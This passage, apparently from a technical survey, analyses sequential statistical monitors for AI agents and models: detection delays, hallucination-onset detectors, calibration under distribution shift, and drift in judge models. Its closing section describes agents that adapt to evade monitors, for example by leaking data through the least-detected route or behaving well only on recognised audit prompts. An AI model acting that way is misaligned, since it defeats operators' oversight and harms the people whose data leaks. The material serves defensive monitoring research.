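When four flags occur in a row, the first should multiply the monitor's ratio by 4 and each repeat should multiply it by 0.60/0.43, or 1.4, so the true ratio is about 11. A monitor that assumes independence multiplies by 4 for every flag, reaches 256 and raises an alarm.

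The monitor can account for dependence between steps by dividing each observation's probability given the past in a faulty run by its probability given the same past in a sound run. These ratios are fair bets in a sound run, so Ville's inequality again limits false alarms. However, the designer must know four probabilities instead of two, and the clustered flags contain less evidence. The average gain in a faulty run falls from 0.140 to 0.054 per step. With a threshold of 100, the mean wait for an alarm rises from about 33 steps to about 85.

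### How much evidence a learned score carries

Even when steps are independent, a learned score may weigh them badly. Let Y be the amount that a CUSUM rule adds to its running total at each step. Y should be negative on average at normal steps and positive on average at faulty ones. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) uses a classical approximation to work out how quickly such a rule can detect a fault.

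First, find the positive number ω for which e^(ωY) has a mean of 1 at normal steps. With a high alarm threshold h, the average run length to false alarm γ is then roughly e^(ωh), and the mean delay is roughly h divided by the mean of Y at faulty steps. Combining the two gives

delay ≈ log γ / I, where I = ω × (mean of Y at faulty steps).

I is the score's information rate. It replaces the KL divergence D in the earlier formula for the smallest delay and can never exceed it. To see why, multiply the probability of each observation at a normal step by e^(ωY). Because this factor has a mean of 1, the results are again probabilities, and they describe some distribution q. The score therefore behaves like the exact log likelihood ratio for a fault with distribution q. If the actual fault has distribution P₁, then

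I = D − KL(P₁‖q).

The rate equals D only if q is the actual distribution. Otherwise, the delay grows by a factor of D/I.

For example, a designer may expect faulty steps to raise flags 35% of the time when the true figure is 20%. The score's information rate is then 0.086 instead of 0.140, and the delay at γ = 12,000 rises from 67 steps to 110. If the designer expects 50%, the score subtracts too much for each step without a flag. The total then falls on average even in faulty runs, and the monitor will miss most of those runs.

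Double counting, by contrast, doubles Y but halves ω, so the information rate stays the same and only the threshold is wrong. Calibration on whole runs corrects the threshold automatically, but it cannot recover evidence lost by a badly shaped score.

### Detecting the start of a hallucination

Itkin, an independent researcher, measured this loss in a preprint on hallucinations, passages in which a language model makes things up. The monitor reads a text token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and should raise the alarm soon after the first hallucinated token. The test used 2,700 generated texts from RAGTruth, a collection in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Of these texts, 943 contained a hallucination.

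For each token, the monitor received 33 numbers, including text statistics and the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its own words. Itkin estimated the KL divergence between hallucinated and faithful tokens at 3.5. With an average of one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens, Lorden's bound gives a minimum detection delay of (log 100)/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The table compares four detectors at the same false-alarm setting.

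| Detector | Mean delay among caught onsets | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Decision-tree classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, alarm on its current output | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network, outputs added up by CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

Both versions of the recurrent network, which carries a memory from one token to the next, caught fewer than a third of onsets. According to the abstract, the same is true of every detector, but in the paper's results the decision trees caught 40%. The mean delay covers only the onsets that were caught. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting until the end of the text, the mean rose to 56–66 tokens.

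Most of the improvement over the linear classifier came from better scores for individual tokens. Replacing the classifier with decision trees saved 12.9 tokens, and adding up the trees' scores with CUSUM saved another 4.5. The recurrent network's memory saved a further 1.9, which could be due to chance.

The recurrent network's score had an information rate of 0.78, about 4.5 times smaller than the estimated divergence. This rate implies a delay of 5.9 tokens, half the delay Itkin observed. Rescaling the network's confidence cannot change the rate, and a more flexible recalibration raised it only to 0.87. Adding a feature based on whether the model contradicted itself when asked again increased the estimated divergence by 0.83 but did not make alarms faster.

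Dependence may explain the remaining factor of two, since the network's scores for neighbouring tokens had a correlation of 0.94. But the standard correction for correlated scores predicts a delay of about 126 tokens, which is far too long. It applies to tests that last much longer than the correlation, and here the scores stay correlated for about 22 tokens, twice as long as a typical detection takes. Operators therefore can't rely on either formula to predict this monitor's delay.

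### How far to trust the floor and the delays

The floor of 1.3 tokens depends on a Gaussian estimate of the divergence. Itkin treated the 33 numbers as independent and normally distributed, although a CUSUM rule built on the same assumption took about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier. A second estimate, based on distances between neighbouring data points, gave a divergence of 2.8 and a floor of 1.6 tokens. This supports little more than the order of magnitude, because the same estimator gave purely random features a contribution of −0.59 instead of zero.

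The bound is also asymptotic, so it is least reliable when the predicted delay is only one or two tokens. It treats the features of successive tokens as independent, even though some are running averages or totals, so Itkin expects the true floor to be higher.

The 1% false-alarm limit applies to each token. For a text of about 120 tokens, this gives about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms are independent. Tightening the limit to 1% per text (γ = 12,000) roughly doubles the predicted delays. For the recurrent network, the prediction rises from 5.9 to 12 tokens, and the observed delay under the per-token limit was already twice the prediction.

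Lorden's theory assumes that a fault continues until the monitor detects it, but hallucinated passages last only about 11 tokens on average. In Itkin's model, only about a third last 12 tokens or more. Many alarms therefore come after the passage has ended, but Itkin still counts them as detections.

Under this rule, even random alarms catch many onsets. Suppose a text has 130 tokens, the hallucination begins after token 60, and a monitor has a 1% chance of raising an alarm at each token. The monitor reaches the onset without an alarm 55% of the time, and in half of those cases it raises one before the text ends. It therefore catches 28% of onsets, with a mean delay of about 31 tokens, almost the same as the linear classifier. This comparison is rough because real texts vary in length. The recurrent network's shorter delay is better evidence that it responds to hallucinations than its catch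 rate is.

### Hidden Markov models and kernel CUSUM

Scores may be correlated because the agent's situation changes in ways the monitor cannot see. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, model such changes for self-driving cars. Their monitor tracks the errors of a system that predicts where nearby vehicles will go. These errors are low in routine traffic and higher in complicated scenes, so a rise does not necessarily mean that the system is facing conditions outside its training.

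Guo and Su describe normal errors with a hidden Markov model that has a low-error and a high-error state. The estimated probability of switching states from one step to the next was 15–32% on highways and around 90% in the most chaotic urban scenes. The monitor could calculate conditional likelihood ratios if the designer also had such a model for faulty behaviour, but no such model is available after an unforeseen change.

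Kernel methods need only examples of normal behaviour. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two observations are. In *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the monitor continuously compares new observations with a database of normal ones and can detect any change larger than a chosen distance.

*Data-Driven Quickest Change Detection in (Hidden) Markov Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to dependent observations. The monitor collects a block of m observations and forms all pairs of neighbouring observations. It then calculates the distance between these pairs and pairs from a normal reference sequence, subtracts a fixed offset, and adds the result to a CUSUM total. Pairs can reveal a change in the order of observations even when the frequency of each observation stays the same. For example, an agent that alternates "edit, test"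 and one that repeats "edit, edit, test, test" use both commands equally often, but only the second produces the pair "edit, edit".

The designer still has to know three things:

- The reference sequence must represent normal behaviour.
- The process must forget its starting point quickly and settle into a stable pattern. An agent whose first plan shapes the whole run may never do so.
- The offset must be larger than the typical distance between two normal blocks and smaller than the distance that a fault produces. The designer therefore needs some idea of the smallest fault that matters.

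Zhang and colleagues prove that the average run length to false alarm grows exponentially with the alarm threshold, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Their proof requires blocks long enough that the offset exceeds 2a, where a limits the random variation within a block. Even for independent observations, a is at least √(2/(m − 1)). For blocks with m = 10, the offset would have to exceed 0.94, but their experiment used 0.30 and 0.35. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the false-alarm figures measured in the experiments.

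The proof also contains a faulty step. It bounds the mean of e^(qS), where S is one block's contribution to the total, by a quantity that shrinks to zero as q does, although the mean itself tends to 1. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded variables, repairs the step and gives q = 4 × (offset − 2a) in the bound

average run length to false alarm ≥ m × e^(q × threshold).

Suppose observations are independent, blocks have 100 steps, the offset is 0.5 and a fault produces a distance of 0.8. For γ = 12,000, the threshold is about 5.5. A fault adds roughly 0.3 per block, so detection takes around 18 blocks, or 1,800 steps, which is far longer than a run of 120 steps.

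Monitors detect faults much faster when their thresholds are chosen by simulation. In a simulated solar power system, Zhang and colleagues compared their kernel method with a CUSUM rule based on a circuit model with one incorrect value. Both detected a fault in about 20 steps, but the kernel method raised a false alarm about once every 4,500 steps and the model-based rule once every 225. A slightly wrong model can therefore cause more false alarms than having no model of the fault.

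Guo and Su apply the kernel method to driving. They created faults by shifting recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre, which more than doubled the prediction errors. In their main comparison, the kernel method had a delay of 17.5 steps and the next-best method had a delay of 26.9. The setting for this comparison is hard to interpret because they give the mean time to false alarm as "≈ 2" without a unit, and a rule that decides once every 50 steps cannot have a worst-case delay of 17.5 steps.

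Their offset also equals the average distance measured on normal blocks, so the total has no average downward drift. The false-alarm theorem requires that drift. Without it, the time to a false alarm grows roughly with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially.

### Generalised likelihood ratios

If the designer knows what kind of change to expect but not its size, the monitor can estimate the size during the run. A generalised likelihood ratio replaces the unknown values with those that best fit the observations. In the original flag example, with independent flags, the designer would know that the normal rate is 5%, but the faulty rate could be anything.

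The best fit always makes a fault look more plausible than it should. If the first step is flagged, the best-fitting faulty rate is 100% and the ratio is 1/0.05 = 20. If the second step is also flagged, the ratio rises to 400, well past a threshold of 90. In a normal run, an ordinary likelihood ratio has a mean of 1, but the generalised one has a mean of 2 after one step and about 14 after 120. A single check after 120 steps would therefore need a threshold about 14 times as high to keep the same simple bound on false alarms, and checking at every step requires a further correction.

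The problem grows with the number of unknown values. Itkin tried a generalised ratio on the 64 numbers in the recurrent network's memory, allowing a change in any direction. Among caught onsets, the ratio's mean delay was 18.1 tokens, compared with 11.5 for the network's single score.

The monitor also has to check every possible starting point of the fault, which takes longer as the run continues. Searching only a recent window saves time, but Jarboui and Perchet (2021) point out in *Quickest change detection with unknown parameters* that the length of a window used to estimate faulty behaviour adds an unavoidable delay.

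For one kind of dependent fault, Sun and Zou (2024) avoid the search in *Quickest Change Detection in Autoregressive Models*. Before the fault, their monitor receives only independent, normally distributed noise. Afterwards, it receives the same noise plus a hidden disturbance whose value at each step depends on its recent values. Their rule calculates the conditional ratios as if the disturbance had begun at the first step. This works because the effect of the disturbance's starting point gradually fades, and they prove that the rule's detection delay is asymptotically optimal.

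When the disturbance's properties are unknown, the rule adjusts its estimates slightly after each observation instead of refitting them to the whole record. Sun and Zou prove a lower bound on the rule's average run length to false alarm. The designer must still know the noise distribution and the general form of the disturbance. Sound behaviour must also be independent from step to step, which is usually not true of an agent.

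### Least favourable distributions

A designer can avoid estimation by preparing for the fault that is hardest to detect. If faulty steps raise flags at least 20% of the time, the hardest case is exactly 20%. Statisticians call this case the least favourable distribution. A CUSUM rule built for it keeps its bound on the average run length to false alarm, because that bound depends only on normal behaviour. Faults that are easier to detect trigger an alarm at least as quickly on average.

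This caution adds little delay when the fault is more obvious than expected. If faulty steps raise flags half the time, the rule built for 20% needs about 15 steps to detect the fault at γ = 12,000, and a rule built for 50% needs about 11. But if faulty steps raise flags only 10% of the time, the total falls on average and the monitor misses most faults.

Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues prove in *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2024) that this approach can minimise the worst-case delay even when the fault changes over time, such as a signal that strengthens as an aircraft approaches. The designer must know the exact distribution of normal observations and a set that contains every possible fault. One sequence of distributions in that set must be the least favourable at every step, meaning that every other fault tends to produce larger observations. Larger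 observations must also always be stronger evidence of a fault. Hou and colleagues note that this method, unlike generalised ratios or averages over many possible faults, lets the monitor update its total without returning to earlier observations.

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024), an earlier driving study, applies the method to prediction errors. When the researchers do not know how a fault will change the errors, they assume it raises them by at least a fixed amount and build the rule for exactly that increase. In the later comparison by Guo and Su, a rule of this type with a suitable minimum increase had a delay of 16.4 steps, about the same as the kernel method's 16.7. A well-chosen minimum increase can therefore be as useful as a large set of normal examples.

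The proof by Hou and colleagues requires independent observations, so it does not cover clustered flags. In the clustered example, a sound agent raises a flag 43% of the time after a previous flag, while a faulty agent raises one 10% of the time after a quiet step. If each type of agent had a single range covering every history, the range for sound agents would have to extend up to 43% and the range for faulty agents down to 10%, so the two would overlap. The designer would need separate limits for steps that follow a flag and steps that follow a quiet step, which would require knowing how the agent's past affects its next step.

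## When deployed behaviour differs from the calibration runs

A threshold set on labelled runs keeps its error limits only while later runs resemble the labelled ones. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the calibration and test cases came from different user tasks, and a monitor with a 10% limit on false alarms reached 20%. An agent in daily use moves away from its calibration runs in several ways:

- New tasks and users arrive. A monitor calibrated on bug fixes may meet an accountant who wants thousands of duplicate records deleted.
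- The developer updates the agent's model, and the new version plans, phrases and errs differently.
- Tools change. If a search tool starts returning longer results, every later run contains different text.
- The monitor itself changes. A verifier that runs on a provider's servers can get a new version overnight, after which the same run receives a different score.
- The agent or its users respond to the monitor. A developer may train the agent to avoid alarms, and users learn which wording gets a request through.

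Because users adapt to earlier answers, as Xie notes, runs can stop being exchangeable even if nobody updates anything.

### How much a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of the fault-free runs used for calibration and Q the distribution of fault-free runs in deployment. With its threshold fixed, the monitor raises the alarm on some set A of runs, and calibration ensures that P(A) is at most α. P(A) and Q(A) can differ by at most the total variation distance, so

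Q(A) ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q) ≤ α + TV(P, Q).

If the calibration guarantee holds for 95% of calibration sets, so does the new limit. If it holds only on average over calibration sets, the new limit also holds on average, provided the new run is independent of the calibration runs. The alarm depends only on the highest suspicion score in a run, so TV(P, Q) can be replaced with the total variation distance between that score's distributions under P and Q, which is never larger.

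Suppose the target false-alarm rate is 1%, and 3% of sound runs in deployment are clean-up tasks of a kind that calibration never included. If all of these trigger an alarm and the other runs behave as before, the false-alarm rate is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 3.97%, just under the 4% that the bound allows.

The same argument applies to faulty runs. If their distribution shifts by 3%, a miss rate of 10% can rise to 13%. Users complain about wrongful interruptions, but a missed fault raises no alarm. In the earlier example with one faulty run in 10,000, a million runs gave 10,089 alarms, 90 of them real. At a miss rate of 13%, the monitor would catch 87 faults instead of 90, a drop too small to notice when the total number of alarms varies by about 100 through chance alone. Even a monitor that caught no faults would raise only 90 fewer alarms. An operator who investigated every alarm would then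 find no real faults and might conclude that the agent had improved.

Faulty runs can also change far more than runs overall. If every faulty run changed completely, the distribution of all runs would shift by at most 0.01%, but the miss rate could reach 100%. A change that lowers every suspicion score is just as misleading, because it reduces false alarms while increasing misses.

### Xie's case for sequential alarms

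No operator can calculate the distance between deployed behaviour and the calibration runs in advance, since it depends on runs that have not happened yet. Xie argues that operators of deployed language models should therefore monitor reliability continuously, as factories monitor product quality, and check whether the system's behaviour has changed as well as whether its answers are good. They would choose a score linked to safety or performance, estimate its normal behaviour, and apply a stopping rule that detects lasting departures from it. An alarm could lead to recalibration, an audit, human review or the suspension of a feature.

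The article is a short discussion piece without experiments, so its argument depends on how well such alarms work. The methods below apply the stopping rules from earlier sections to a sequence of whole runs or test items instead of the steps of one run. Their alarms, here called shift alarms, indicate that something has changed since calibration but do not identify a faulty run.

### Conformal test martingales

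A conformal test martingale tests the hypothesis that all runs so far, including the calibration runs, are exchangeable. For each new run, the operator calculates a conformal p-value, which is the share of all runs so far, including the new one, that have a higher suspicion score than the new run. The operator breaks ties at random. If the runs are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

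The operator then bets against this pattern. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the payoff

1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.

With ε = −1, a run with p = 0.02 multiplies wealth by 1.48 and a run with p = 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. The mean payoff is 1 under exchangeability, so by Ville's inequality, an alarm set to go off when wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if there is no shift. No payoff exceeds 1.5, so even a drastic change takes at least 12 runs to detect. This version needs no labels, because the suspicion score is available for every run. Prinster and colleagues mostly use scores that compare a prediction with the correct answer, which requires labels.

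A test can miss a shift that was already present when the test began. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that the p-values then look normal, because the shifted observations are exchangeable with one another. Even when a shift that cut a classifier's accuracy by more than 10% came shortly after the start, only a small fraction of the paper's martingales detected it. Keeping a large set of old calibration runs in the comparison helps, although new runs gradually dilute it.

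Harmless changes also break exchangeability, and Prinster and colleagues address this by weighting the earlier observations. If clean-up tasks have become four times as common, each earlier clean-up task counts four times as much in the p-value. The hypothesis is now that the mix of inputs has changed exactly as the weights describe, while the relation between inputs and correct answers has stayed the same. A classifier estimates the weights during deployment. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when this adaptation begins and helps to explain a later alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the second does not, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

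In a test on medical expenditure data, the mix of patients shifted in a way that did not harm the predictions. The standard martingale raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 observations on average to detect it across three datasets. A betting test of the error rate by Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537 to 803, with the same 1% limit on false alarms. The comparison is a little uneven, because the martingale only has to detect that something has changed, while the other test has to detect that errors have become more common.

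The false-alarm guarantee for the weighted form requires correct weights and bag sufficiency, a condition under which each new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. A user who rephrases a request because the latest run failed would violate this condition. Early versions of the paper left the condition out, and the corrected version includes a counterexample with three observations. Independent observations satisfy the condition, so the correction does not affect the experiments.

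### Testing whether an error rate exceeds its limit

An operator may not care whether behaviour has changed as long as the error rates stay within their limits. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test this directly. Their hypothesis is that the expected loss at every step, given everything observed before, is at most a chosen limit ε. The loss z lies between 0 and 1, and the operator must learn it after each decision. Wealth is multiplied each time by

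1 + λ(z − ε),

where λ depends only on past losses and stays below 1/ε. A shift alarm at a wealth of 1/δ is false with probability at most δ, however the data change and however the steps depend on each other.

For false alarms, z is 1 if the monitor interrupted a sound run and 0 otherwise. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true rate has risen to 4%. The best bet multiplies wealth by 4 after a false alarm and by 0.97 after any other sound run. Log wealth then grows by about 0.026 per run and reaches ln 100 after roughly 180 runs. Only runs with an alarm need a reviewer, because no other run can contain a false alarm. But if the alarm stopped the agent, the reviewer has to judge an unfinished run.

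The same test needs far more runs to detect a rise in the miss rate. If the miss rate doubles from 10% to 20%, the best bet gains about 0.044 per faulty run, so the test needs about 104 faulty runs. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, someone would have to review about a million runs to find that many, including runs that raised no alarm. Both figures assume that the operator knows the new rate and starts betting when the shift begins. Timans and colleagues set λ from the losses so far, and their delay bound is larger the longer the sound period before the shift.

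Experiments tested the method on images with a growing share of outliers, satellite photographs taken over several years, and a ship's gas turbine as it wore out. Among the methods that stayed within the false-alarm limit, the betting test had the shortest delays. A running average of the losses reacted sooner but raised too many false alarms.

Even if no shift alarm has sounded, the error rate may be above its limit, because enough evidence may not have accumulated yet. If the data never changed, the operator could reverse the hypotheses and prove that the rate was below the limit, and that proof would hold for future runs. Timans and colleagues stress that nobody can give this assurance when the data can shift arbitrarily.

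### Detecting harm without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's errors. They use labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one that separates high from low true errors and one for the estimates. In deployment, they count how often the estimate exceeds its cut-off. They test the hypothesis that the average share of high-error observations is no more than a chosen tolerance above its original level.

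The estimates can be poor as long as they put most observations in roughly the right order. However, the false-alarm guarantee assumes that observations that look bad but have low errors are no more common than they were in the labelled data. In the experiments, this held about half the time, and otherwise the excess was often below one percentage point. That is small compared with the study's shares of high-error observations, which reached up to 50%, but one percentage point is the whole of a 1% false-alarm target. For an agent, a wave of legitimate clean-up requests would violate the assumption.

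Across thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same detector raised an alarm when given the true errors. A simpler method that averaged the estimated errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts and the simpler one detected 1%.

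The derivation drops all high-error observations that the estimator fails to flag. This controls false alarms, but it leaves out the faults that matter most to an operator worried about misses. If a verifier's blind spot grows, estimates from the same verifier will not reveal it.

### Auditing a model after an update

An operator can also test a model on chosen prompts instead of waiting for real work. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit that sends each prompt to the old and new versions of a model and uses a scoring program to rate both answers, for instance for toxicity. The audit tests the hypothesis that the distance between the two distributions of scores is at most a tolerance ε. It requires the old version's answers and an automatic scorer, but no access to either model's internals and no human labels.

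A small neural network φ learns from earlier prompts how the scores differ. For the next prompt, with scores b and b′, the payoff is

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

If the hypothesis holds, the numerator has a mean of at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the bet is fair and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. If the network learns well enough, the test eventually detects any larger change.

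Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small open models, producing ten altered versions of each. With a tolerance of zero and α = 5%, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 samples. The false positive rate stayed below 5% when they compared unaltered models with themselves. With a tolerance equal to the effect of changing the model's sampling settings, the test still detected all five versions that further training on unrelated tasks had made more toxic.

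The method is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which alter behaviour only after a particular trigger. If one prompt in 100,000 contained the trigger, an audit of 2,000 prompts would include it only 2% of the time. The method also requires a scorer for the behaviour in question, and Richter and colleagues regard measuring deception and deliberate underperformance as an open problem.

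### When the judge changes instead of the agent

Suppose an operator uses a strong language model to judge an agent's work, and the scores start to fall. Either the work has got worse or the judge has got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with anchor items, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored. The current judge scores an anchor at regular intervals, and a betting test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. A change in the agent's work cannot affect the anchors, so a change in the gap must come from the judge.

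Li simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300, and repeated each case 60 times. The judge scored one of 200 anchors for every five items. In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a newer and slightly more lenient model, replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the judge stayed the same but received a stricter scoring prompt. The table gives the results for a dataset of rated assistant answers, and the delays are medians. Page–Hinkley is related to CUSUM, and its threshold here was set on 60 streams without a change.

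| Detector | False alarms without a change | New judge model | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test on anchors | 3% | 97% detected, 498 items | 97% detected, 370 items |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% detected, 130 items | 73% detected, 138 items |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% detected, 555 items | 65% detected, 530 items |

The rolling z-test, which Li describes as common industry practice, compares a recent window of scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every observation, without correcting for the repeated checks. Its short delays are misleading, because in 16 of the 60 streams it raised an alarm before anything had changed. These results are the strongest support here for Xie's recommendation, or at least for using valid sequential tests where operators already watch a dashboard. On a second dataset of summaries, the betting test had the same false-alarm rate and detected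 83% of the model changes, while Page–Hinkley detected 40%. Both detected all of the prompt changes.

A separate betting test monitors the product's scores. If both tests raise alarms, Li attributes them to the judge unless the anchor alarm comes more than a set number of items after the product alarm. With an allowance of 300 items, this rule attributed the alarms to the judge in 110 of 120 streams with the stricter prompt. Half of those streams also contained a real decline in quality, so the operator still has to check the product with a corrected judge. Anchors must also be scored often enough. With 50 anchors and one anchor scored per 20 items, the rule wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams.

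The guarantee relies on an exact baseline. Li takes the baseline from one stored score per anchor, so it is exact only if an unchanged judge would give the same scores again on average. If the judge's scores vary from call to call, the baseline would be slightly wrong, and over a long enough stream the test could flag that error as a change in the judge.

Anchors are one of the few ways an operator can notice early that a verifier is missing more faults. They are recorded runs, including faulty ones, that the operator stores and scores again whenever the verifier may have changed. If the verifier caught 95 of 100 recorded faults last month and catches 80 today, the operator can see the problem without waiting for new faults. Anchors cannot be used to detect a change in the agent, because they contain only its old behaviour.

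### What reweighting and recalibration can repair

After a shift alarm, the operator can sometimes reuse the old runs with new weights. Suppose 10% of calibration runs were clean-up tasks with a false-alarm rate of 5.5%, and the rest had a rate of 0.5%, for 1% overall. If clean-up tasks grow to 40% of deployment, the overall rate rises to 2.5%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.3, so the general bound would have allowed a rate of up to 31%. Giving each old clean-up run a weight of 4 and every other run a weight of 2/3 reproduces the new mix, and the operator can then choose a higher threshold that meets the 1% target. Weighting makes the estimate less precise. By a standard approximation, 1,000 calibration runs weighted this way carry about as much information as 500 unweighted ones.

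Reweighting the calibration runs cannot account for a kind of task that never occurred in them. It also does not help if an updated agent behaves differently on the same tasks, because the old runs do not contain the new behaviour. Xie notes that the old guarantees may then have to be suspended and rebuilt.

Recalibrating the monitor requires new labelled runs, and at least 29 of them must be faulty to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 10% of faulty runs. If one run in 10,000 is faulty, reviewers would have to read about 290,000 randomly chosen runs to find that many, and the developer may release another update before they finish. Each recalibration could also produce a bad threshold. After 20 independent recalibrations at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one has done so is as high as 64%.

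Rolling risk control avoids full recalibration by adjusting the threshold after every labelled run. In Timans and colleagues' version, each adjustment is proportional to the difference between the loss and its limit. For a 1% false-alarm limit, a false alarm raises the threshold 99 times as far as a sound run without an alarm lowers it. The average error rate approaches the limit in the long run under a very wide range of shifts, but the rate in any particular week can be much higher. A user could exploit the rule by provoking a few false alarms to raise the threshold before attempting something harmful.

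### Agents that adapt to the monitor

All of these repairs assume that behaviour changes for reasons unrelated to the threshold. If a developer penalises an agent for alarms during training, the agent can earn a better reward by misbehaving less or by misbehaving in ways that the monitor misses. New calibration runs would represent the adapted agent only until further training changed its behaviour in response to the new threshold. An agent that can recognise audit prompts could also behave well on them and differently elsewhere.

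Suppose an agent can leak data in three ways, which the monitor misses 1%, 5% and 60% of the time. If 60% of the faulty calibration runs use the first way, 35% the second and 5% the third, the overall miss rate is about 5%. An agent that has learned to avoid alarms would use the third way every time, and the monitor would miss 60% of its leaks. Because an average over past faults does not protect against this adaptation, the operator needs a guarantee for the worst case in a stated set of behaviours.

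The operator can bound the miss rate separately for each way of leaking data. To show with 95% confidence that all three miss rates are at most 10%, the operator needs at least 39 faulty runs of each kind, with no misses. Here the third way would fail this requirement, and the operator would have to block it or observe more of it. These bounds still assume that the agent carries out each kind of leak as it did in the test runs.

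A condition on every step gives stronger protection, such as the earlier requirement that each step of a faulty run has at least a 20% chance of raising a flag. The resulting limit on misses holds however the behaviour varies within this condition, because the worst case is a chance of exactly 20% at every step. But an agent that lowered its flag rate to the normal range would almost always be missed.

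The guarantee is therefore only as reliable as the reason for believing that the agent cannot go below 20%. Past runs don't provide that reason, because the agent had not yet adapted when they were recorded. A restriction outside the agent's control might provide it. For example, if files can leave a system only through a gateway that records every transfer, the agent cannot send a file without leaving a record, even if it disguises its commands.
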